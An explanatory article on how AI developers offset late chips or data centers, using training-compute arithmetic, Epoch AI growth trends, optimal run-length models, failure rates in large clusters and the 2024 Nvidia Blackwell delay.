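# How AI developers keep training compute growing when chips or data centers arrive late

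## Training compute and what a delay takes from it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers (parameters) as they process text, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which developers install by the thousand in data centers. Models trained with more compute have generally been better. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that larger scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

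The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that pace needs a steady supply of new hardware, but chips and data centers can arrive late. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were delayed in 2024, and a finished data center may have to wait for power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a developer has to plan a large training run long before the hardware for it exists. The loss from a delay depends on which part of the training compute it affects.

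### The four terms of the product

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a company can work out whether the size of its model brings it under the EU's AI Act. They contain a simple formula for training compute C:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips and L is the run length, the time in seconds from the start of training to the end. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilization, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Utilization stays well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's notes on its methods, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs.

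*Apertus* (2025), the technical report for an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, gives the training compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates that the run takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once the system works properly. The GPUs belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. For the H100, the best-known chip of that generation, the European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Running constantly at that speed, 4,096 chips would perform 3.15 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The run needed 21% of that, so U is 0.21.

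That is below Epoch's 30–50%, mostly because of how the GPU-hours are counted. The 90 days on 4,096 GPUs come to 8.8 million GPU-hours, but the Apertus developers also give a count of about 6 million for the main run, which leaves out failures, downtime and the time for loading the model. With the smaller number, utilization is 32%. The formula can count an hour when the chips were idle as a longer run or as lower utilization, but it has to include that hour, because a developer who is short of time loses it either way.

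A second way to estimate C needs no hardware data. For most language models, the compute is close to 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 7% of their own figure. Epoch prefers this method when it has the details, because estimating from hardware usually involves guessing the utilization.

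The most useful part of the Commission's method for delays is its rule for runs in which the number of chips changes. The developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. Suppose half of the 4,096 GPUs for Apertus had arrived 45 days late. With only 2,048 chips for the first half of the 90-day run, the developers would have had three-quarters of the planned compute. Making up the missing quarter would have taken another 22.5 days with all the chips. If a run uses several types of chip, H is their average speed, weighted by the number of each type.

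The formula covers the training of one model, but a developer uses its chips for much else. The Commission leaves out exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how AI companies spend a lot on such experiments before they commit to a long run. A developer's fleet, all the chips it owns or rents, can therefore be much larger than the N of its biggest run.

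### How fast each term has grown

Epoch AI has split the growth of training compute into these terms. Its researchers started with its database of notable models and removed those fine-tuned from an existing model. They then kept the models released from 2018 onwards that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at the time of their release, which left 63. For each term, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its value against release date, so the slope gives a constant annual growth rate. They repeated the fit on 500 random resamples to see how much the result depended on particular models.

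| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed (H) | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Number of chips (N) | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Run length (L) | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Training compute (C), fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips contributed about 40% of the growth, run length about a third, and chip speed the rest. The three rates multiply to only 3.65x, compared with the direct estimate of 4.17x, because some data are missing. Epoch knows the run length of some models and the number of chips for others, so it fitted each trend to a somewhat different set of models. When the researchers fitted the product using only models with all three values, they got 4.27x, and the difference from the direct estimate was not statistically significant.

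The table omits utilization because Epoch had figures for only 22 models. Among those, utilization grew by perhaps 1.1x a year, with an interval of 1.0x to 1.2x that includes no growth.

The rest of the data are also limited. The sample has only 63 models, and many of the values are estimates because the developers of the largest models often publish neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. In a separate count, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it inferred the compute from benchmark scores where a developer had reported no details. Epoch grades its estimates by their possible error: the best should be right to within a factor of 3, the middle grade to within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones to within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is graded speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the model's hardware.

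Errors of that size partly cancel out in a trend over many models, and the decomposition holds up reasonably well when Epoch changes its analytical choices. Using the five or fifteen largest models instead of ten gives similar growth rates, although the share of growth that comes from more chips rises to 48% among the top five. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth of chip speed to 1.6x a year. A smooth curve fits chip speed worst, because chip speed stays flat for a while and then jumps when developers move to a new generation. Epoch also tried a stepped curve and found no significant difference in average growth, but the steps matter a great deal to a developer whose next generation of chips is late.

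### Five times a year as the yardstick

Epoch AI now estimates in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months.

The step from 4.2x to 5x probably reflects the choice of models more than any acceleration. The decomposition covers AI models of every kind since 2018, while the newer figure covers only language models and begins in 2020. An Epoch AI analysis with data up to May 2024 had already found both rates: 4.2x a year for frontier models of all kinds after 2018, and about 5.0x for the ten largest language models after mid-2020. The second estimate had a wide interval, from 3.1x to 7.3x. The first excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used enormous compute for their time; including them lowered growth after 2018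 to 3.3x.

The hardware that arrives late today is mostly meant for large language models, so 5x a year is the more fitting rate, and all conversions into months use it unless another rate is given. It is also the stricter of the two rates, because a given amount of extra compute covers fewer months of growth when the trend is faster.

The conversion itself takes one line. If the trend multiplies compute by 5 in 12 months, it multiplies compute by 5^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to a multiple f and solving for t gives

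t = 12 × ln f / ln 5

where ln is the natural logarithm. One month of the trend is worth about 14% more compute.

A margin is anything a developer can adjust to get more training compute without the late hardware. Its slack is how much more compute the developer can still get by adjusting it, measured either as a multiple f or as the number of months compute would take to grow by f on trend.

| Multiple of compute (f) | Months of trend at 5x a year | Months of trend at 4.2x a year |
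|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.25x | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.41x | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 2x | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 3x | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| 5x | 12.0 | 13.5 |

At 4.2x a year, every entry is 12% larger, so the choice between the two rates changes the entries but not their order. Across Epoch's interval, a doubling equals between 4.6 months of growth (at 6x a year) and 6.0 months (at 4x).

Logarithms also make margins easy to combine, because multiplying the multiples corresponds to adding the months. Two independent margins of 1.41x, each equivalent to 2.6 months, together give 2x, or 5.2 months. Margins that draw on the same chips or the same building are not independent and do not add up in this way.

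The same formula converts lost compute into months behind the trend. A run with half its planned compute is 5.2 months behind, and one with three-quarters, as in the example of the late Apertus chips, is 2.1 months behind.

The conversion also shows that a single model's training compute is weak evidence of a delay. Even the estimates with the best grade in Epoch's database are uncertain by a factor of 3, or 8.2 months of trend in either direction, which is too imprecise to detect a delay of a few months. The Commission, which has developers estimate their own compute, accepts an error of 30%, or between two and three months. A model can also fall below the trend because its developer wanted a smaller one, not because chips were missing. An article in Transformer counts GPT-5 among the models smaller than Grok 4, although OpenAI released it a month after xAI released Grok 4, and points to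 heavy investment in more efficient algorithms.

### Late chips and late sites

A chip delay means that a new generation of accelerators arrives later, or in smaller numbers, than the developer planned. In the simplest case, the data center is ready and has power, and the developer fills it with older chips, which are still available. The developer then has as many chips as planned and can train for as long as planned, but chip speed, H, does not increase.

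The loss is therefore limited by the ratio between the speeds of the two chip generations. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes about 300 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100. A developer who had planned a run on H100s but had to use the same number of A100s would have got less than a third of the compute, a loss equal to 8.9 months of trend growth. If half of the H100s had arrived and A100s had replaced the rest, the average speed would have been about 645 trillion and the loss 3.2 months. The 3.2-month figure is optimistic because it assumes that the slower chips would not have slowed down the faster ones.

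Over many runs, the effect of a late chip generation looks much smaller. Chip speed grows by an average of 1.41x a year, so if a whole series of generations came six months late, compute would be lower by a factor of 1.19, or only 1.3 months of growth at the trend rate. That is the effect on the frontier over several years. The larger number applies to a run scheduled between the planned and actual delivery dates, so it is the relevant one for whether a developer can keep a particular model on schedule.

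A site delay means that a data center, or its power supply, is ready later than planned. It reduces N, because chips that are paid for and in working order may sit unused in a warehouse. The loss depends on how much of the run was planned for that site, and the ratio between chip generations does not limit it. *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and a developer with a site of that kind may well plan most of a run around it. If all the chips are of the same type, the run loses 5.2 months of trend growth when the late site was to supply half of them, and a full year when it was to supply four-fifths.

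A late site often lowers H as well, because new buildings tend to receive the newest chips. Suppose half of a run's chips are in an old data center and the other half, which are twice as fast, are meant for a new one. Without the new site, the run loses two-thirds of its compute. This sets it back 8.2 months, compared with 5.2 months if all the chips were equally fast.

However, a delayed site may open before the training run ends. Epoch AI thinks developers could add new chips to a run already under way, with some engineering effort. Under the Commission's rule of adding up compute across periods, the amount of lost compute then shrinks with each week the site is in use.

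When new chips arrive late, a developer has space and power but too little computing speed. Buying more chips of the older type can help, as long as the building and its power supply can support them. If the data center is late instead, extra chips are useless until there is somewhere to run them.

### Growth that the trend already contains

The 5x trend already includes larger clusters and longer training runs as well as faster chips. A developer who adds chips or weeks of training at the usual pace therefore only keeps up with the trend. Only growth beyond that pace offsets a delay, and counting the usual growth as well would count it twice.

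Epoch's decomposition estimates that training runs for large models have lengthened by 1.53x a year since 2018, while its later analysis of 38 language models released since 2020 gives 1.4x, with an interval from 1.3x to 1.5x. Suppose a developer trained last year's model for 100 days and trains this year's for 200. At those two rates, the run would have lengthened to between 140 and 153 days anyway, so only the remaining increase, a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, can make up for late hardware. That increase is worth between 2.0 and 2.7 months, compared with 5.2 months for the full doubling.

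The same applies to the number of chips. A developer whose cluster grows by 1.69x in a year is only matching the average growth rate in the decomposition, so the added chips don't make up for a delay.

Growth in training compute may already depend heavily on the margins that developers could use to cover a delay. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the largest runs keep growing by 5x a year, the supply of new chips explains only half of that factor. Runs that lengthen by 1.4x a year bring the total to 3.5x. The remaining 1.4x or so would have to come from better utilization or from putting a growing share of the world's chips into the largest runs. The comparison is rough, because the 5x rate is an average since 2020 and chip sales grew much faster in 2023, by roughly 6x. But it suggests that developers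 use part of this slack even in years without delays. When a margin stops growing, the trend slows even if all the hardware arrives on time. Without longer runs, for example, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

A developer whose data center or chips are late can train for longer, buy more chips of an older generation, split the run across several sites, rent capacity, or move chips from other work into the run.

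## Longer training runs

A developer can use its existing chips to put more compute into a model by training it for longer. A six-month run uses twice the compute of a three-month run on the same cluster and needs no extra chips or power. But chips and training methods keep improving in the meantime. A model that spent two years in training would have an outdated design by the time it was finished, and a competitor who started a year later on better chips could overtake it.

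### The best length for a fixed deadline

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a training run can get before starting later would have been better. It assumes that a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed end date T, and chooses the date S on which to buy chips and start training. Starting later gets the developer better chips for the same money, but leaves less time to use them.

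Suppose that price-performance, the computing speed one dollar buys, grows at a steady rate g:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(gt)

The compute per dollar by the deadline is the price-performance on the starting date multiplied by the length of the run:

F(S) = P(S) × (T − S)

To find the best starting date, differentiate F with respect to S and set the result to zero:

P(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

P(S) is never zero, so the bracket has to be. The best run length is therefore

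L = T − S = 1/g

Here g is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the annual multiple. Sevilla and colleagues used 0.281 for hardware, so price-performance grows by 1.32x a year and the best run length is 3.55 years, or about 43 months. If the developer waits one more month to start, the chips are 2.3% better, but the run loses one of its 43 months, which is also 2.3%. The lost month would outweigh the better chips only if the run were shorter than this.

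Nobody trains a large model for three and a half years, partly because training methods improve as well as chips, so the same result takes less compute each year. Researchers often express this as growth in effective compute, which gives each operation more weight when the algorithm makes better use of it. Budgets also grow, so a developer who waits may have more money to spend. If these quantities all grow exponentially, the best length for a training run is one divided by the sum of their growth rates.

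For algorithms, Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate of a 44-fold improvement over seven years, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.541 per year. For budgets, they took the growth rate of training compute, which was then doubling every 6.3 months, and subtracted the part due to hardware, which left 1.03 per year.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
|---|---|
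| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 14.6 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets, with chips added during the run | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last two rows drop the assumption that the developer buys everything at the start. If the developer can spend new money on new chips during the run, it has no reason to delay the start until its budget has grown. Budget growth then no longer affects the best length, which returns to 3.6 years.

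The final row dates from May 2026, when Epoch added a case that Sebastian DeLorenzo had developed. Chips can join the run at any time, but the developer settles the algorithm at the start. With h, a and b for the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and budgets, the best length L solves

(1 + a/(b + h)) × h × L + (a × b/(b + h)²) × (e^((b + h)L) − 1) = 1

There is no simple formula for L, but a computer can easily solve the equation, and the 2022 rates give 10.2 months. If a is zero, the second term vanishes and L = 1/h again. When algorithms are improving, rising budgets affect L again, even though the developer can spend the money as it comes in. This is because much of the run's computing happens late, on chips that arrive after the start but still have to use the old algorithm.

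Sevilla and colleagues expected the real limits to be lower than their estimates. Hardware and budgets grow unpredictably, so developers have reason not to commit money to a long project, and those who rent chips have even more reason to wait.

### Nine months, and what a hardware delay adds

The weakest number in the 2022 calculation was the rate of algorithmic progress, which came from computer vision and predated much of the work on language models. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at 3x a year, with an interval from 2x to 6x, and the growth of hardware price-performance at 1.35x a year. The natural logarithms of these two rates add up to 1.40, so the longest sensible run is 12/1.40, or 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training runs for frontier language models keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with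 an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch left rising budgets out of the update because it thinks developers can add chips during a run. The 2026 equation suggests that leaving them out was too generous. *Trends in AI* puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. If budgets grow at that rate and the other factors keep their 2025 rates, the equation gives a run length of only 6.4 months.

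In either case, a run can exceed the best length by a few months with little loss of efficiency. At the 2025 rates, the best length is 8.6 months, and six-month and twelve-month runs both achieve about 94% of the effective compute per dollar of a run that long. A three-month run achieves 67%. Extending a run from 3 to 8.6 months therefore raises effective compute per dollar by only about half, even though it almost triples the training compute.

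If hardware stops improving, a developer gains less by waiting, so longer runs make more sense. But the effect is small, because hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the combined rate of hardware and algorithmic progress. If hardware stopped improving and algorithms kept improving by 3x a year, the limit on run length would rise from 8.6 months to 12/ln 3, or 10.9 months. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters much more. Also without hardware progress, the limit would be 17 months if algorithms improved by 2x a year and less than 7 months if they improved by 6x.

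According to Epoch AI, the performance buyers got per dollar of AI chips rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. The formula gives a limit of 10.4 months at the slow rate and 6.7 months at the fast one. A developer planning a run in early 2024 would have needed to know when the slow period would end, and smooth growth rates are a poor guide to that.

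### What it costs to finish later

A fixed deadline makes the calculation simple, but a developer whose hardware is late often cannot keep to one. If the run has already begun, the developer can lengthen it only by finishing later, and frontier training compute keeps growing in the meantime. The following arithmetic is not Epoch's, but it uses Epoch's growth rate of 5x a year.

Suppose a developer extends a run from four months to eight. The compute doubles, which is worth 5.2 months of the trend. But the model also comes out four months later, so the net gain is only about 1.2 months. For an extension from L₀ to L months, the net gain is

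12 × ln(L/L₀)/ln 5 − (L − L₀)

| A four-month run extended to | Compute | Months of trend gained | Months of delay | Net gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.25x | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 1.5x | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 months | 1.88x | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 months | 2x | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 months | 2.5x | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 3x | 8.2 | 8.0 | 0.2 |

If training compute grows 5x a year, the net gain from a longer run peaks at 12/ln 5, or about 7.5 months. Beyond that, each extra month of training adds less compute than the trend adds in a month, so the net gain shrinks. This calculation again uses Epoch's 1/g, with g as the growth rate of training compute. The peak would come at 8.7 months if the trend were 4x a year, and at 6.7 months if it were 6x.

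Extending a training run gains more when the planned run was short. A developer who extends a three-month run to 7.5 months gains 2.3 months net, while one who had planned a six-month run gains less than a week. Runs also normally lengthen by 1.4x a year, which reduces the gain. Last year's four-month run would become 5.6 months this year anyway, and extending it further to eight months gains only 0.3 months. So if a chip generation is half a year late, extending the run at the end makes up for only a small part of the loss.

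### Starting earlier

The developer gains much more if it can add the extra months at the beginning. A run that starts four months earlier on chips already in place and ends on the planned date also has twice the compute, but it doesn't delay the release, so the full 5.2-month gain counts.

Starting a training run earlier only works if the developer learns of the delay early enough and has free chips. It also means using an older recipe (the architecture, data and training settings). If algorithms improve by 3x a year, a run that starts four months earlier needs 1.44x as much compute for the same result, so doubling the compute multiplies effective compute by only 1.39. The developer keeps up with the trend in training compute, but the model improves less than it would if the same compute were used with the newer methods.

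In many site delays, some of the planned chips are ready on time, and a developer who starts training with those loses less time than one who waits for the rest. In the Apertus example, with half the chips 45 days late, the run needed only 22.5 extra days. In general, when a share s of the planned computing speed is available from the start and the rest arrives d months late, the delay adds (1 − s) × d months to the run.

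Sometimes a developer can't combine old and new chips in one run and has to choose. At the end of 2024, by Epoch's price estimates, Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 offered 1.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. A developer with a fixed budget and nine months until its deadline would have got more compute by waiting for GB200s than by using H100s for all nine months, but only if the GB200s arrived within about 4.3 months. This comparison ignores improvements in algorithms during the wait, which would make waiting somewhat more attractive.

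### How long runs have been

How much a developer can gain from longer runs depends on how long runs are today, and data on that are limited. In Epoch AI's published list of notable AI models of all kinds, run lengths have grown by 1.2x a year since 2010. The pattern is more uneven among the largest language models on the list and two others that had less compute but longer runs.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
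|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
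| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Runs became six times longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then stopped lengthening. The six models on the list that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP all trained for between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times the compute of GPT-4 in a slightly shorter run, so its developer, xAI, got the whole increase from more and faster chips. If the largest runs still took 90 days in early 2025 and have lengthened by 1.4x a year since, they will reach 8.6 months in the spring of 2028, about a year later than Epoch's central estimate.

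The two runs in the table that lasted longer than four months came from smaller developers, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and LG AI Research in South Korea. Developers with fewer chips may accept longer runs because they have no other way to get the compute. The longest runs in the full list were for game-playing systems. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days but used less compute than GPT-3.

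Very little is public about frontier runs since Grok 3. The 90-day Apertus run is from 2025, but Apertus is far below the frontier. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs without giving its length. It reports 678 interruptions, at an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that comes to about 74 days of training, possibly spread over more than one run.

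If the largest training runs still take about three months, developers have a good deal of room to extend them. Extending a run to 8.6 months would raise its compute by 2.9x, equivalent to eight months of growth at the trend rate, if developers could start early enough. If they had to finish later instead, the delay would reduce that gain to 2.3 months.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

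*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written for a 2023 mentorship program that paired Epoch researchers with Harvard students, tests whether the 1/g model describes what developers do. Its dataset began with 746 training runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 remained. The longest lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest version of Epoch's limit (5.4 months under the estimates of the time) but was consistent with all the others.

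The data fit the assumptions behind the limit less well. If developers weighed longer training against waiting for better chips, they should mostly have used recent chips, but the average run used a GPU that was 2.5 years old and offered about half the performance per dollar of the best available. Within a given year, longer runs should also have used worse hardware, because they started earlier. This relationship appeared only in 2016, which had just four data points. Restricting the sample to longer or larger runs did not improve the fit.

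The post gives two main reasons for the mismatch. First, new chips come out every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. Second, a company that buys chips still owns them after the run, but Epoch's model treats them as worthless after the deadline, which exaggerates the cost of buying late. Members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, also said that hardware and software progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it. The post puts the probability that the model misdescribes past decisions at more than 95%.

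The test has weaknesses of its own. Its evidence that developers weren't optimizing includes the finding that longer runs got more compute per dollar. But compute per dollar is price-performance multiplied by run length, so it is bound to rise with run length when run lengths differ as widely as they do in this sample. The sample also has few runs of the size that matters here.

Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the original article, replied in a comment that he still found the argument compelling as an upper bound. Run lengths had grown by about 30% a year over the previous decade, and recent large runs took up to 90 days, so simple extrapolation gave nine-month runs by 2030. He agreed that other things also influence how long developers train. As he understood it, they mostly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. But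 he expected a limit of about a year to hold while hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

The post disagrees with Epoch less than its title suggests. It concludes that Epoch's limits remain plausible, and puts its own rough limit at about six months for runs before 2030. Competition over release dates makes runs shorter than the most economical length, so a developer can ignore price-performance and still stay below Epoch's limit. The net-gain calculation is meant to measure the same competitive pressure that Sevilla describes. This pressure may explain why the largest runs stayed near three months when the economic limit was much higher. A developer with late hardware will therefore probably end its run because of rivals' release schedules before the age of its chips becomes a reason to stop.

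### Hardware failures

In a typical large run, all the chips have to work at the same time, so when one fails, the whole run stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint). In 2022 this was a serious obstacle to long runs. Sevilla and colleagues point to the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose developers could not keep 128 servers training for more than a day or two without having to fix a failure by hand.

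Automation now helps long training runs keep making progress despite frequent interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network faults, summarizes Meta's figures for Llama 3, which trained on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of them. Its effective training time, the share of time spent making progress, was still more than 90%. The paper also cites a ByteDance system that reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

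Meta's newer job on 32,000 GPUs did about as well, at 95–97%. Assuming eight GPUs to a server again, Llama 3 had 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and the newer job had 2.3. The leading cause was now high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor and caused 23% of interruptions. Memory may remain a problem, since *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs quickly, cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s. Many failures don't require a repair, though. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures.

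The failure rate depends mainly on the number and type of chips, so a cluster that loses 4% of its time to failures over four months also loses 4% over eight. The extra months provide almost their full compute. Adding chips increases the share of time lost. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and need up to ten minutes to recover from each one, partly because reconnecting so many chips takes over three minutes. That would leave only 44% of the time for training, compared with 96% for 32,000 GPUs. Three times the chips would then provide only 1.4 times the compute, which the smaller cluster could match by running 40% longer.

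To avoid this loss, the Meta researchers divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80%. Tripling the number of chips would then provide 2.6 times the effective compute. However, the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes may be pessimistic. If servers failed at the same rate as in the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure only about every 50 minutes, and the older method would also reach 80%.

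New chips can also be unreliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, reports that failures left part of the cluster persistently unavailable. A developer who keeps a run going on well-tested chips avoids these early problems, which makes a chip delay slightly less harmful.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting a fault, is harder to deal with because it doesn't stop the run when it occurs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it and cites an estimate by Google of one such event every week or two during the training of Gemini. At Meta, 37 interruptions of the newer job involved these numerical errors, and engineers traced them to seven servers, sometimes after several days of investigation. In a longer run, there are more chances for an error to damage the model before anyone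 notices. The developer then has to return to a checkpoint from before the error, so an extended run needs older checkpoints as well as the latest one.

### An outdated recipe

Epoch's limit depends mostly on the assumption that developers cannot improve the algorithm once a run has begun, but in practice they can change some of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. After 7 trillion, the developers switched to a newer mix of training data. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and raised it again over 1,000 steps to keep training stable. After this main phase, called pre-training, they trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text and longer documents.

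The K2-Horizon team kept the learning rate constant until the end of pre-training. Many developers reduce it gradually along a curve that ends on a planned date, as the team did for its smallest model. That makes a run awkward to extend, because the updates to the model have become small by then. With a constant rate, a developer can continue for another month if new chips are late. The team got the effect of a gradual reduction by averaging the last few checkpoints, then lowered the rate in the next stage. The planned length still mattered somewhat, because the team chose another setting, the weight decay, based on the total number of tokens.

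A model's size and architecture are much harder to change during a training run than the run's length. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer who extends a run with a fixed number of parameters can only add tokens. A developer who knows from the start that the run will last eight months can choose a larger model instead, and will usually get a better result from the same compute. An unplanned extension therefore usually improves the model less than a planned one that adds the same number of FLOP.

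The limit on run length rises if developers can update part of the recipe during a run. If they could adopt half of all algorithmic progress this way, so that only the other half of the rate counted against an early start, the limit at the 2025 rates would be 14 months instead of 8.6. Nobody seems to have measured the real share. It probably varies a great deal, since developers can add a new data mix to a running job but usually have to start over to change the architecture.

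### When a run has no clear end

Run length is easiest to define for pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and it increasingly includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a checker scores the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers can repeat this with new tasks for as long as the model keeps improving.

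Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, took 13.3 days, of which 4.7 were reinforcement learning and the rest training on examples. The developers trained five versions of the model for different kinds of task, partly in parallel, and merged them in a few minutes. The 4.7 days therefore count only the longest chain of steps that had to run in sequence. The figures also leave out the gaps between stages, when the team was preparing data, running experiments or waiting for chips, so the calendar time was longer. More compute does not always mean more days. The family's 7-billion-parameter model needed 14.1 days of post-training, slightly more than the largest model.

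A developer whose hardware is late can also repeatedly post-train an existing model, releasing improved versions while it waits to pre-train a larger one. The four months counted against an extended run in the net-gain calculation then matter less, because customers do not have to wait until training ends to get a better model. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, which Epoch AI says used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training of a smaller model. In September 2025, Epoch expected that training compute would probably not fall again with GPT-6.

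## Buying more chips of the older generation

A developer waiting for a new generation of accelerators can often still buy the old one. The older chips are slower (a lower H in the formula for training compute), so the developer needs more of them (a higher N) to reach the planned training speed. Several large AI companies had reason to consider this in 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips were late and its older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, were still on sale.

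### The Blackwell delay

In spring 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's Blackwell chips would start shipping in its second quarter, according to Quartz. In early August, The Information, a technology news site, reported that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more and push large shipments into the first quarter of 2025. The report came from two unidentified people who helped produce the chip and its server hardware, according to Wong (2024), *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*. An unnamed Microsoft employee and one other person said Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week. Nvidia wouldn't comment on its conversations with customers, but told The Information that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year.

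DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, relayed more details. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had found the fault in a part that connects two Blackwell GPUs in a GB200, which combines the two GPUs with an ordinary processor. Nvidia was changing the design and needed another test run before mass production. Large clusters usually take three months to set up after delivery, so customers could no longer expect to open Blackwell data centers in early 2025. Google had reportedly ordered more than 400,000 GB200 chips, and Microsoft had expected to have 55,000 to 65,000 ready for OpenAI by the first quarter.

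Nvidia confirmed part of this with its quarterly results on 28 August. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, to improve the yield (the share of chips that work). According to CRN's *Nvidia*, Huang told analysts that the new mask was complete and that the design had needed "no functional changes". Nvidia expected to ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell products in its fourth quarter, which ended in January 2025. Fortune considered this just within an earlier promise to start in the second half of the year, but it was about two quarters later than Huang had forecast in the spring.

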